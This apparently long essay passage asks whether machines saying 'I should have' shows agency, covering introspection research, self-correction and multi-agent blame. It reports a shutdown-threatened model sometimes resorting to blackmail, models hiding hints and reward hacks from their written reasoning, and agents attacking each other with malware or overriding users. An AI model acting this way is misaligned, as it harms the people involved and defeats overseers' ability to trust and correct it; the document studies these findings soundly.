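Researchers would find it hard to rule out copying by removing blame from a language model's training data. They could delete every text that contains "blame" or "should have", but people also blame each other with phrases like "thanks for nothing" and "I was open the whole time". Researchers would also have to delete novels, court reports and match commentaries. A model trained on what remained might not learn enough language to answer their questions.

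Agents that learn without human text can't copy counterfactuals from it. Researchers could train simulated soccer players from scratch, rewarding each mainly for the team's goals and slightly for goals it scores itself, so that selfish play is possible. The players could send each other a few signals that have no meaning at the start. The researchers would not reward the signals themselves or program any response to them. They could then test whether any signal came to work like "you should have passed".

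Because the game is a simulation, the researchers could go back to any missed shot, replace it with a pass and see what happened. They could also check whether the pass had looked like the better choice from where the shooter stood. They could then compare three explanations of a signal that teammates send after missed shots:

| After a missed shot | Alarm for any failure | Hindsight about the result | Criticism of the choice |
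|---|---|---|---|
| A pass looked better and would have scored | Signal | Signal | Signal |
| A pass looked better but would have failed | Signal | No signal | Signal |
| A pass looked worse but would have scored | Signal | Signal | No signal |
| A pass looked worse and would have failed | Signal | No signal | No signal |

The pattern in the last column would be the most interesting, because a fair critic judges a choice by what the shooter could have known. But that pattern alone wouldn't amount to blame. The researchers would also have to test whether players treated a selfish shooter differently from one with a faulty camera, whether a shooter could answer the signal in a way that restored cooperation, and whether players accepted the same criticism of their own shots. Because people who watch enough meaningless signals will eventually find one that looks like an apology, the researchers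 should decide in advance what would count as evidence of each.

If all of this developed, nobody could say the players had copied it from people. This would be much better evidence for Pearl's view than a chatbot's reproach, because something about playing together would have made the signals useful. An objector could still say that training had produced an efficient system for correcting faults, and Véliz would add that the players felt nothing.

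Failure would show less, because the players might be too simple or the game might give them too little reason to criticise each other. We also couldn't conclude anything from it about language models, which learn in a different way. Children learn to blame from adults who scold them and explain why, and nobody thinks a woman's anger at a friend who lied to her is fake because she learned the words from her parents. A language model that learned to blame from human text could likewise have made the practice its own, but its words alone can't show that it has.

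## Does "I should have" describe the machine that says it?

Pearl's robots blame each other, but a robot can also say "I should have passed" about its own shot. The remark implies that the robot had control over what it did, and engineers can check this by examining the robot. If the claim is true, and the robot makes it because it is true, self-blame is a stronger sign of agency or free will than blaming others, which implies only that the listener had control. If the robot has merely learned that people say such things after a mistake, the remark is not evidence that it had control.

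### What would make the remark true

Suppose a robot shoots, misses and says, "I should have passed. I was too eager to score." Part of this is a judgement that passing was the better choice, given what the robot knew. The rest is about the robot, and is true only if passing was an option, eagerness led to the shot, and less eagerness would have led to a pass. If the engineers saved the robot's complete state just before the shot, they can test these three conditions in a simulation.

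| Claim | Check | Result that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Passing was an option | Send the legs the command to pass | A jammed leg can't make the pass |
| Eagerness led to the shot | Lower the priority of scoring and rerun | The robot still shoots |
| Less eagerness would have led to a pass | See what the robot does in that rerun | The robot dribbles |

If the robot chooses partly at random, the engineers need many reruns. If it passes in 30 of 100 unaltered reruns and in 80 of 100 with the lower priority, the robot was right that eagerness made the shot more likely, but eagerness didn't guarantee it.

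Nobody can run these checks on a person. A coach can put a player in a similar position a week later, but the player will remember the first shot.

Researchers already examine language models in a similar way. When a model does something harmful, researchers at Anthropic try to establish whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and went ahead. They look at what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs or when they disabled part of the model. They treat the model's written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what produced the act.

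The Russian news site The Insider (2026) described an experiment that shows why altering a model's internal state can reveal more than asking the model about it. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant that learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model began to answer, and it never resorted to blackmail. When the researchers switched these patterns off, it sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. If the model had explained its restraint by saying that it doesn't threaten people, the explanation would have left out the effect of these patterns.

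A remark can also be true by luck. A robot that printed "I was too eager" after every miss would sometimes be right. To count as a report, the remark has to depend on the state it describes. If a faulty camera caused the next miss, the robot should mention the camera instead. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers check whether a model's report about a decision shares computational structure with the decision itself.

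A very simple machine can pass both tests. The toy robot with two rules was always right when it said it shot because "the goal was near", since its programmer had connected that explanation to the rule it followed. Language models can give far more varied explanations, but no programmer has connected them to what causes the models' behaviour.

### Asking models what would have changed their answers

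Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether seven language models could identify what would have changed their own answers. In one task, the models predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 2018, given only the person's age and education. Mayne and colleagues tested each model on all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, which showed exactly where its answer switched. They did the same for house prices and heart disease.

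They then asked each model how a case would have to differ for it to give the opposite answer, and put the revised case to the model in a new conversation. Suppose a model predicts that a 25-year-old earns less than $50,000, but would predict more if she were 34 or older. The statement "I would have said more if she were 50 with a doctorate" may be true, but it reveals little about where the model's answer changes. "I would have said more if she were 26" would reveal much more if it were true, but the model would still give the same answer at 26.

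The models made both kinds of mistake. When Mayne and colleagues asked for any change that would reverse the answer, the models' suggestions worked 97% of the time on average in the income task, but went much further than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time in all three tasks, but when it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, in 46% of cases it described the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, the average success rate in the income task fell to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found an exact smallest change only 15% of the time.

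Mayne and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations of these failures. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91% of the changes that had failed still failed under every wording, so unstable answers weren't the main problem. Difficulty measuring the size of a change wasn't the main problem either, at least for o3, which always picked the house most similar to a given one from four options.

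The models may not have considered what they themselves would do. In 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if the question were about another system. Telling it to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation, so there is "no optimisation pressure to develop a self-model".

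*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found a similar weakness. In one example, a model had to rewrite a maths problem so that the answer would become 25, but the answer to its new problem was 22. Nearly all the models could offer such revisions, but their answers to the revised problems often differed from the ones they had aimed for.

The models' accounts of themselves were partly accurate. They correctly identified that a much bigger house would change their answer, and few people could give the exact size that would change theirs. Mayne and colleagues didn't test people for comparison. More capable models have since appeared, though general ability didn't clearly help the seven they tested. The results are a good reason to distrust "I would have passed if the defender had been one step closer", but not necessarily "I would have passed if I had seen you".

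### Whether models know themselves better than others know them

Models may do better if researchers train them to predict themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option when given a particular input. The first model predicted itself better than a second model trained on records of what the first one actually did, and it remained accurate after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour.

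The second model is like a teammate who has watched every game a player has played. If the player can still predict her own choices better, she presumably knows something that the teammate couldn't learn by watching. Philosophers call such knowledge privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice directly in yourself but other people have to infer from your face or what you tell them.

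Other experiments have found no such advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Researchers also disagree about whether models can detect their own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its temperature after writing a sentence. But a model that has just written a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, which suggests that it is guessing the setting from the kind of sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models predict their own temperature no better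 than they predict that of other models. The review concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

However, a model can be right when it says "I should have" without having privileged access to its own workings. A man who notices that he has slammed three doors can correctly conclude that he is angry. Similarly, a model could reread a conversation, see that it never opened the file it was describing, and correctly say, "I should have opened the file." Any other careful reader could say the same about the model, so the remark wouldn't show that it had privileged access.

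Researchers could test whether a model explains its own failures better than an outsider does. They could have a model explain its failures on many tasks, and train a second model to explain the same failures from the same transcripts. Then they would change whatever each model had blamed and rerun the tasks. If the changes based on the first model's explanations fixed more of the failures, its "I should have" would contain information that an outsider didn't have.

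### Planted thoughts

In an ordinary conversation, researchers can't distinguish a model's genuine report about itself from an invented one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this problem by planting the states that the model had to report. Lindsey added a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, to Claude's own activity. Lindsey had told the model that this might happen, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. On some trials, Lindsey injected nothing.

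Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named the right concept before the concept had affected any text from which the model could have inferred it. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* reports a success rate of about 20% for the two best models and quotes Lindsey saying the ability "emerged without training". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that anything else the model adds about the experience may be invented.

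An experiment in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to "I should have", because the researchers asked a model about something earlier in the conversation. They planted concepts in the earlier text of a Qwen model, which then usually denied that anything had happened. But its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting the concept, which faded in the last layers before the answer. When the researchers first gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of the planted concepts instead of 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

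The model was worse at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had planted. With the document, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61 without it. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry log<sub>2</sub> 9, or about 3.17 bits.

So a model's denial that it meant to cut corners could be false even if the denial carries information about the model's intention. The model's statements about itself also depend on how its training text describes machines like it. It might blame itself too often if that text is mostly stories about remorseful robots, or too rarely if it is mostly denials that machines have intentions.

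Noticing a planted concept is also much easier than knowing why one acted. The concept is foreign to what the model is doing, whereas eagerness to score may influence everything a robot does. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) partly closes this gap. It trained models to report some of their own low-level signals, and found that the components that detect planted concepts also help with these reports. However, a model may also learn to give the right report without relying on the state in question, which the paper calls causal bypass. Varying the state during training makes this less likely, because a report must then depend on the state to stay correct.

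### When training changes the words but not the conduct

Models often leave out important causes when they explain their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

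An explanation that leaves out a hint isn't always false, because the hint may have influenced steps that the model did write down. Exame also reports a study by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who used other measures of whether written reasoning reflects its causes. For some models, more than half of the explanations that researchers would have rejected for not mentioning the hint passed on those measures.

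Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can make such omissions more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an analysis of one such training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The analysis looked for "reward hacks", shortcuts that get a high score without doing the task properly. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

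Features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, though anyone who read only its reasoning might have thought it was hacking less. If the number of hacks grew at the same rate, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, so most hacks still seem to have been discussed, but in less obvious terms.

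This was a small run, and Google didn't use it to produce any released model. But in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. If that pressure penalised signs of hacking, the model could avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and the second may have been easier. For the same reason, a company that rewarded a model for writing "I should have asked first" might get a model that wrote this more often without asking more often.

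### People invent reasons too

People often give wrong explanations of their own behaviour as well. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right. When asked why, they mentioned things like the quality of the knit. None mentioned the pair's position, and almost all denied that it could have influenced them.

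In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and handed them the chosen photograph so that they could explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and some explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

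Language models make a mistake much like the shoppers'. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a 2023 experiment in which models saw multiple-choice examples whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then favoured the first option in new questions.

Defenders of machine agency can point out that the shoppers were agents even though they didn't know why they had chosen as they did. This is a good answer to the claim that a language model can't be an agent because it invents its reasons, but it gives no reason to think that the model is one. We have plenty of other evidence that shoppers pursue goals and choose between options, and we would need similar evidence about the model.

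The shoppers' ignorance was also limited. The stockings were identical, so they had no good reason to prefer one pair, and something trivial could decide their choice. They would surely have known why they had come to buy stockings rather than gloves. The models in Mayne and colleagues' experiment were similarly more accurate about the major influences on their answers than about the exact point at which the answers changed. The omitted hints are more worrying because they were enough to change the answer.

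### How good a self-model does a machine need?

Pearl and Mackenzie asked only for a superficial self-model, which would sometimes leave the machine unable to explain itself. The experiments on people are compatible with this requirement, but the shoppers would fail a stricter requirement to know the real causes of their actions.

Self-blame can also affect what someone does next. A player who says "I should have passed" accepts a standard that her teammates can hold her to in the next game. Suppose she says that she shot because she hadn't seen the winger, when in fact she wanted the glory. Her explanation is false, but it has changed her play if she now looks for the winger before every shot. A machine's mistaken account of itself could be useful in the same way. Engineers could test this by deleting the account from the machine's memory and seeing whether it played worse.

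A machine's "I should have" can therefore be connected to its conduct in two ways. The state that caused the act can shape the remark, as in the toy robot's reports about its rules, or the remark can shape what the machine does next. Only the first requires a self-model, and only the first makes the remark a report. If changing the cause of the shot didn't change the remark, and deleting the remark didn't change the next shot, the robot would just be repeating what people say after they miss.

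## Do machines perform better when they blame and correct each other?

Pearl predicted that robots would first reproach each other and then play better soccer. Researchers can test the second part by measuring results, without settling what the robots know about themselves. But almost any feedback helps a learner, so improvement after robots exchange "you should have" messages wouldn't be enough to confirm it. The messages would have to help more than the same information in another form.

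### A version of the prediction that could fail

Suppose a robot shoots with defenders close by and misses. A critic program that can see the whole field works out that a pass would have been better. Researchers then give identical copies of the shooter the same log of the play, but present the critic's finding to each copy in a different form.

| Form | What the copy receives besides the log |
|---|---|
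| Log only | Nothing |
| Score | −0.1 for the shot, +0.3 for a pass |
| Instruction | "Pass when defenders are close" |
| Counterfactual | "You should have passed" |

The copies then play the same new games, with the same computation per decision. Pearl's prediction fails if the copies that were told "you should have passed" do no better than the rest.

Unlike the counterfactual, the instruction specifies when to pass, so the two give slightly different information. Pearl's coach argument depends on that difference. The coach can't list the situations his remark applies to, so he leaves the player to work them out. The counterfactual should therefore help most where a short rule fails, such as when defenders are close but every teammate is offside. If the copies with the instruction did just as well there, the argument would be much weaker.

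Another group of robots should receive the message "you should have passed" after plays chosen at random. If that group improved as much, the message would be helping only by prompting the robots to reconsider, and its content wouldn't matter.

### Strong soccer without reproaches

Robots have learned to play soccer without blaming or correcting each other. Google DeepMind trained simulated humanoid players for two-a-side matches, using recordings of human movement, practice drills and the results of games. The players learned to cooperate with a teammate without sending messages. DeepMind later trained small physical robots to play one against one, so they had no teammates to blame or correct.

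At RoboCup, an annual robot soccer competition, teammates exchange messages mainly about the present, such as where the ball is and which player is going for it. RoboCup has also held contests for coach programs, which watch a simulated game and send the players advice. The advice consists of rules for what to do in each situation, so it is closer to the instruction in the table than to the counterfactual.

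Robots therefore don't need to reproach each other to play well. Pearl could accept this, because he and Mackenzie conjectured only that such talk would make a skilled team better, and none of these projects tested this by comparing teams with and without it.

### Agents that write down what they should have done

Experiments with language models come closer to testing this. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that criticises its own failures in words. One model attempts a task, an evaluator judges the attempt, and another model reads the log and writes a short reflection for next time. The reflection can include what the agent should have done differently at some step and what would have followed. The agent keeps its last few reflections and reads them before trying again, but its underlying model doesn't change.

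Shinn and colleagues tried this on 134 household tasks in a text-based game, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. An agent stopped to reflect if it kept repeating itself or had taken more than 30 actions. At the same point, agents in the comparison group started again without reflecting. The agents that reflected completed 130 of the tasks within 12 rounds, 22 percentage points more than the comparison group, which stopped improving after six or seven rounds. The comparison group often failed because an agent acted as though it was holding something it had never picked up. Reflection removed almost all of these failures.

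This shows that agents do better when they reflect than when they simply start again, but seeing a log of their last attempt might have helped as much. A second experiment tested this on 100 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Some agents saw only the log, and others also wrote a reflection on it. The agents that reflected scored 8 percentage points higher.

That experiment is the closest to a controlled test of Pearl's prediction, and its result supports him. But a difference of 8 points on 100 questions is only eight questions, so chance may explain part of it, as may the extra time to think that a model gets by writing a reflection. Shinn and colleagues didn't compare the reflections with plain instructions. Each agent was also criticising itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether criticism from a teammate would help.

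### When nobody tells the agent it was wrong

After each attempt, the question-answering agents received feedback on whether their answer was correct. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that without such feedback, models struggled to correct their own reasoning, and their answers sometimes got worse.

Reconsidering its answers can lower a model's score. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and then reviews them all. If it corrects a fifth of its 30 wrong answers, it gains 6. If it also abandons a tenth of its 70 right answers, it loses 7 and ends up with 69. A model that already does well has more right answers to lose, so its self-criticism has to be more accurate to improve its score. Identifying the wrong answers first removes this risk, because the model can leave the others alone.

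Later work makes the limitation look less severe. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and let the models continue. A range of models, including some without special training in long reasoning, corrected the errors, sometimes openly and sometimes by continuing from the right value without comment. This shows that a model can sometimes detect a mistake without anyone pointing it out. It doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' result, because continuing from a planted error is a different task from judging a finished answer.

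A teammate can help with mistakes a model misses, especially if the teammate has information the model lacks. But the teammate has to criticise the right action.

### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this for teams of agents that take turns. They define the fault counterfactually. Let τ be the record of a failed run, and let τ<sup>(i,t)</sup> be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. Everything before step t stays the same, and the later steps change to fit the correction. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Then

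Δ<sub>i,t</sub>(τ) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>) = 0, and 0 otherwise.

A mistake with Δ = 1 is a *decisive error*. If a run contains several, Zhang and colleagues hold the earliest responsible.

Suppose a user asks a team what four museum tickets cost on Sunday. A ticket costs $12 on weekdays and $15 on Sundays, so the right answer is $60.

| Step | Agent | Action | Answer after correcting this step |
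|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the Sunday price | No mistake to correct |
| 2 | Browser | Reports the weekday price, $12 | $60 |
| 3 | Calculator | Multiplies $12 by 4 | No mistake to correct |
| 4 | Planner | Reports $48 without checking the price | $60 |

The browser could have read the right price, and the planner could have noticed that the price was wrong and looked again. Either correction would have let the team succeed, so both mistakes are decisive. The browser's mistake came first, so the appropriate criticism is "you should have reported the Sunday price."

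Now suppose that the calculator also multiplies by 3 instead of 4. The team answers $45 if only the browser is corrected and $48 if only the calculator is, so neither correction is enough on its own. Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by correcting the later steps too, which repairs the calculator's mistake and leaves the browser with all the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give the browser and the calculator a responsibility of 1/2 each. That seems fairer, and it is more useful to an engineer, who needs to fix both.

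Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 teams. Of these, 126 came from teams that an algorithm had put together, whose logs had at most 10 steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose logs had up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and step at fault in each failure. Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to do the same in three ways: by reading the whole log, by judging each step in turn, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy when it wasn't given the correct answer to the team's task, which a teammate usually wouldn't have.

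| Percentage correct | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Halving the log | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

When Zhang and colleagues included tests in which GPT-4o had the right answer, the best average accuracy was 53.5% for finding the agent at fault and 14.2% for finding the step where it went wrong. Random guessing finds the step 11.6% of the time on average. Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent but worse than guessing for finding the step. A critic using that method would often blame the right agent for the wrong step, which would not help the agent correct its mistake.

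The answers that GPT-4o had to match are uncertain. The experts read the logs but didn't correct the supposed mistake and run the team again, so nobody checked whether the correction would have prevented the failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Under their guidelines, they also had to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, which may not be the agent that made the earliest decisive one. *DeFA* (2026), which tests a newer method, uses some failures that have more than one acceptable answer, which suits cases like the museum tickets better.

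Later scores are higher, though still below half. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the step-by-step method, using models from three companies, found the right step in 30% to 32% of the generated teams' failures and 17% to 21% of the hand-built team's. Some of these correct answers may come from shortcuts. For example, if the decisive error were in the last step of 30% of logs, a program that always blamed the last step would score 30% without reading the logs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore proposes subtracting the score of the best such rule, which would leave a critic that scored 32% with only 2 points. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that every benchmark it examined had a flaw that let a predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without checking the steps against each other.

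These tests measure whether a critic agrees with the experts, not whether the team improves after hearing the criticism. Correct blame might not help if the agent can't do any better, while mistaken blame might still prompt an agent to look again and find the real fault.

### How teams of agents review each other's work

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents spent eleven days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) includes excerpts from their reasoning. Before agents tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, which could keep them from wasting effort on a false one. Lean rejects faulty proofs, but repeated failures don't show whether a statement is false or just hard to prove.

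On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's plan. The second agent worked through the objection, agreed and dropped the plan, but noted that the statement might still be true. It accepted only as much of the criticism as the evidence supported. On the last morning, a reviewer reported that it had approved a false statement because it had argued for a case instead of computing it. Another agent had computed the case and found a counterexample.

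Two episodes later that day show how a critic can help. At 5:51 p.m., an agent cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation, noticed the mistake on its own and redid the step. At 8:25 p.m., an agent reread a statement that it had approved because of a similar mistake. It found the mistake only because another agent had objected. It blamed itself and decided to post a correction.

In these cases the criticism was correct, and the agents checked it and changed what they did. However, Claude itself chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic didn't run a comparison team without reviewers. The agents also weren't obviously blaming each other, since "This statement is false, and here is a counterexample" would have been just as useful as "you should have computed it."

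A shared record may have mattered more than criticism. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026), earlier attempts at the proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Moving to a platform that showed which statements were still unproved solved the problem.

Martin and colleagues then had 1,000 agents prove the theorem again without that platform. They gave the agents 60 statements to prove, a database for sharing tasks and notes, and a program that checked each proof. One agent led and the other 999 helped. The team finished in 28.7 hours. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that the leader set aside 47 statements that the helpers had judged too hard for the time available, and moved almost all the agents to ten others. The team proved all ten in about 70 minutes. About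 750 helpers built a tree of 2,418 smaller tasks for the hardest part.

This is feedback about the work, and it shaped what the agents did next, but it consisted of estimates, task lists and test results. The speed isn't a fair measure of how well the team was organised, because the agents used a newer model and started with 47 results from the first proof.

Anthropic's researchers compared agents that worked together with agents that worked alone in a search for software bugs. According to a summary by 冷眸 (2026) on the Chinese site Huxiu, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects, discussed their work on a forum and reviewed each other's findings. They found 266 bugs using about 27 million output tokens (short pieces of text). Agents working independently found 21 using about 6.5 million. The group used roughly 100,000 tokens per bug, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents.

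Most of that advantage came from looking in more places. About half of the bugs the group found were outside the core folders that the independent agents had to search. Within the same folders, the two approaches cost about the same per bug. But they found mostly different bugs, with only 12 in common, so the group did add something. The comparison can't show whether this came from the reviews, the forum or the freedom to choose where to look.

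### When blame makes a team worse

Criticism can also do damage if it rests on a false idea of what the others are doing. Infobae's *Anthropic detecta que sus agentes de IA se enfrentan entre sí* (2026) describes another Anthropic experiment, in which three Claude agents worked on the same software project with contradictory instructions and no information about one another. Each typically treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction, and they attacked each other with increasingly aggressive self-replicating malware.

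Some agents worked out that the conflict came from their instructions and not from hostility. They agreed truces, apologised, deleted the malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One model, Mythos 5, reached a peace agreement in 98% of cases, while two older models tended to use force. In Strawson's terms, the agents that worked this out had found an excuse for the others, who had meant no harm. An agent that said only "you should have left my files alone" would have missed this, because each agent was following its instructions.

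Simply making agents more critical isn't a solution either. 冷眸's summary describes groups in which each agent held part of the evidence for a decision. More suspicious agents dismissed correct objections, while more open ones were easier to manipulate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and results, but have more trouble treating each other as lasting peers with goals of their own. Agents can exchange fault messages while treating each other only as tools, but blame, as Darwall and Strawson understand it, requires them to treat each other as peers.

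*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different user but shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. The agents sometimes overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. When the agents shared a budget, it helped to name a leader and state priorities clearly. For the food orders, stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running them again.

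The food orders show how a test of Pearl's prediction could go wrong. A team might seem to gain nothing from "you should have" only because its agents act before reading it. Researchers would have to check that every message arrived in time to affect the next decision.

### What better results would prove

Suppose the copies of the soccer robot that heard "you should have passed" beat all the others. The message would then be useful, and the robots would have acted on it. They would also have learned something that the score and the rule didn't provide, most likely which other plays resemble the one the remark was about. List could treat this as a reason to explain the robots' behavior by what they were trying to do.

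The result would not show that the robots had accepted the remark as blame, because a robot that recognised its teammate's right to complain could score the same number of goals over the season as one that merely used the tip. Strawson, Véliz and incompatibilists would not consider extra goals enough to show agency or free will.

If the copies with the plain instruction did just as well, Pearl would have to give up his account of why robots should talk this way. But the robots could still have free will, since people often freely ignore good advice or manage without it.

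## Is the sign too strong? Agents that never say or think "should have"

A team of soccer robots could improve all season without ever reproaching one another. Pearl offered counterfactual blame as the first evidence of free will, not as a requirement for it, so robots that had free will but never blamed each other wouldn't prove him wrong. They would count only against the stronger claim that a machine that never says or thinks "should have" can't be an agent, or can't be free.

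The absence of reproaches may still count slightly against free will. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that a team has free will, that one free team in ten would exchange reproaches during a season, and that no unfree team would. After a season without reproaches, the observer should lower the probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%. If the robots cannot send messages, their silence is not evidence.

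### When children begin to think about what would have happened

A two-year-old who drags a chair to a shelf to reach the sweets is pursuing a goal, whether or not she can think about chances she has missed. Psychologists' estimates of when children can first do this range from about two to twelve years old.

In a 1996 study by Paul Harris and colleagues, children watched a puppet named Carol dirty a clean floor with her muddy shoes. When the researchers asked what the floor would be like if Carol had taken her shoes off, 75% of three-year-olds and 87% of four-year-olds said it would be clean. Leahy, Rafetseder and Perner (2014), in *Basic Conditional Reasoning*, argue that children can give this answer without counterfactual reasoning, as long as they know that floors generally stay clean when people take off dirty shoes.

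A story about a girl named Marie separates the two kinds of reasoning. Marie gets soaked by rain on her way to the swimming pool, and then jumps in. Children are asked whether she would be wet or dry if it hadn't rained. She would be wet, because she would still have jumped in. Only about 18% of five-year-olds gave this answer, compared with about half of ten-year-olds and 88% of twelve-year-olds. Leahy and colleagues think the younger children drop the pool from the story along with the rain, and answer as if the question were about people in dry weather. In the goalkeeper example, someone who reasoned like this would say that a pass would have scored half the time, because they ignored what the failed shot revealed about the keeper.

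Nyhout and Ganea (2019), in *Mature counterfactual reasoning in 4- and 5-year-olds*, suspect that such stories underestimate children. In a version of the muddy floor story with two muddy visitors, a child may assume that if one had taken off her shoes, the other would have too. Nyhout and Ganea instead used a box that lit up when certain blocks were on it. An actor put on two blocks that could each light it alone, and an experimenter asked whether the light would still be on without one of them. In the first experiment, 72% of four-year-olds and 91% of five-year-olds answered correctly both times. In a later experiment, the actor added the blocks one after the other and the screen went blank before the question, so the children had to remember what had happened, but 75% of four-year-olds and 85% of five-year-olds were still right both times.

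Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Thinking about possibilities* explains that some researchers count any imagined alternative to reality as counterfactual, while others count only thoughts about how the present would differ if a past event had gone differently. Evidence suggests that children develop the narrower ability at about four to six. Young children can also find the questions hard to understand, and *The trajectory of counterfactual simulation in development* notes that yes-or-no answers can show when children fail but not why.

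Rose, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping things*, asked children no counterfactual questions. In the hardest version, Granny drops two basketballs and two friends catch them. The picture widens only after the catches, to show that one ball would have landed on a carton of eggs and the other on the floor. Granny has one thank-you sticker, and the child decides who gets it. From about age five, children gave it more often than chance to the friend who had saved the eggs, and by about seven they did nearly as well as adults. The results are less informative about the youngest children, because many three-year-olds failed a warm-up question about who was standing where.

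These five-year-olds used a counterfactual to give credit without saying it aloud. Fair blame also requires working out what the other person knew, which children may learn to do later. *Imaginative Thought* describes a study in which six-year-olds answered one counterfactual question and one about someone's false belief. About a third got both right, a third got both wrong, and most of the rest got only the counterfactual right. By eight, most children got both right.

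A three-year-old is therefore a goal-directed agent before she can reliably think "you should have". If List is right that chimpanzees probably have free will, she probably does too. She isn't yet fully responsible for what she does, but that is no reason to deny that she acts.

### Rats that look back

An animal that can't speak may still represent what it should have done. Steiner and Redish (2014) looked for this in four rats in *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making*. They used a circular track called Restaurant Row, with four "restaurants" that served banana, cherry, chocolate or plain pellets. At each one, a tone signalled how long the rat would have to wait for food. The rat could wait or move on, but it had only an hour a day to collect its food. Each rat had a fairly stable limit on how long it would wait for each flavour, and usually stayed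 only if the wait was shorter.

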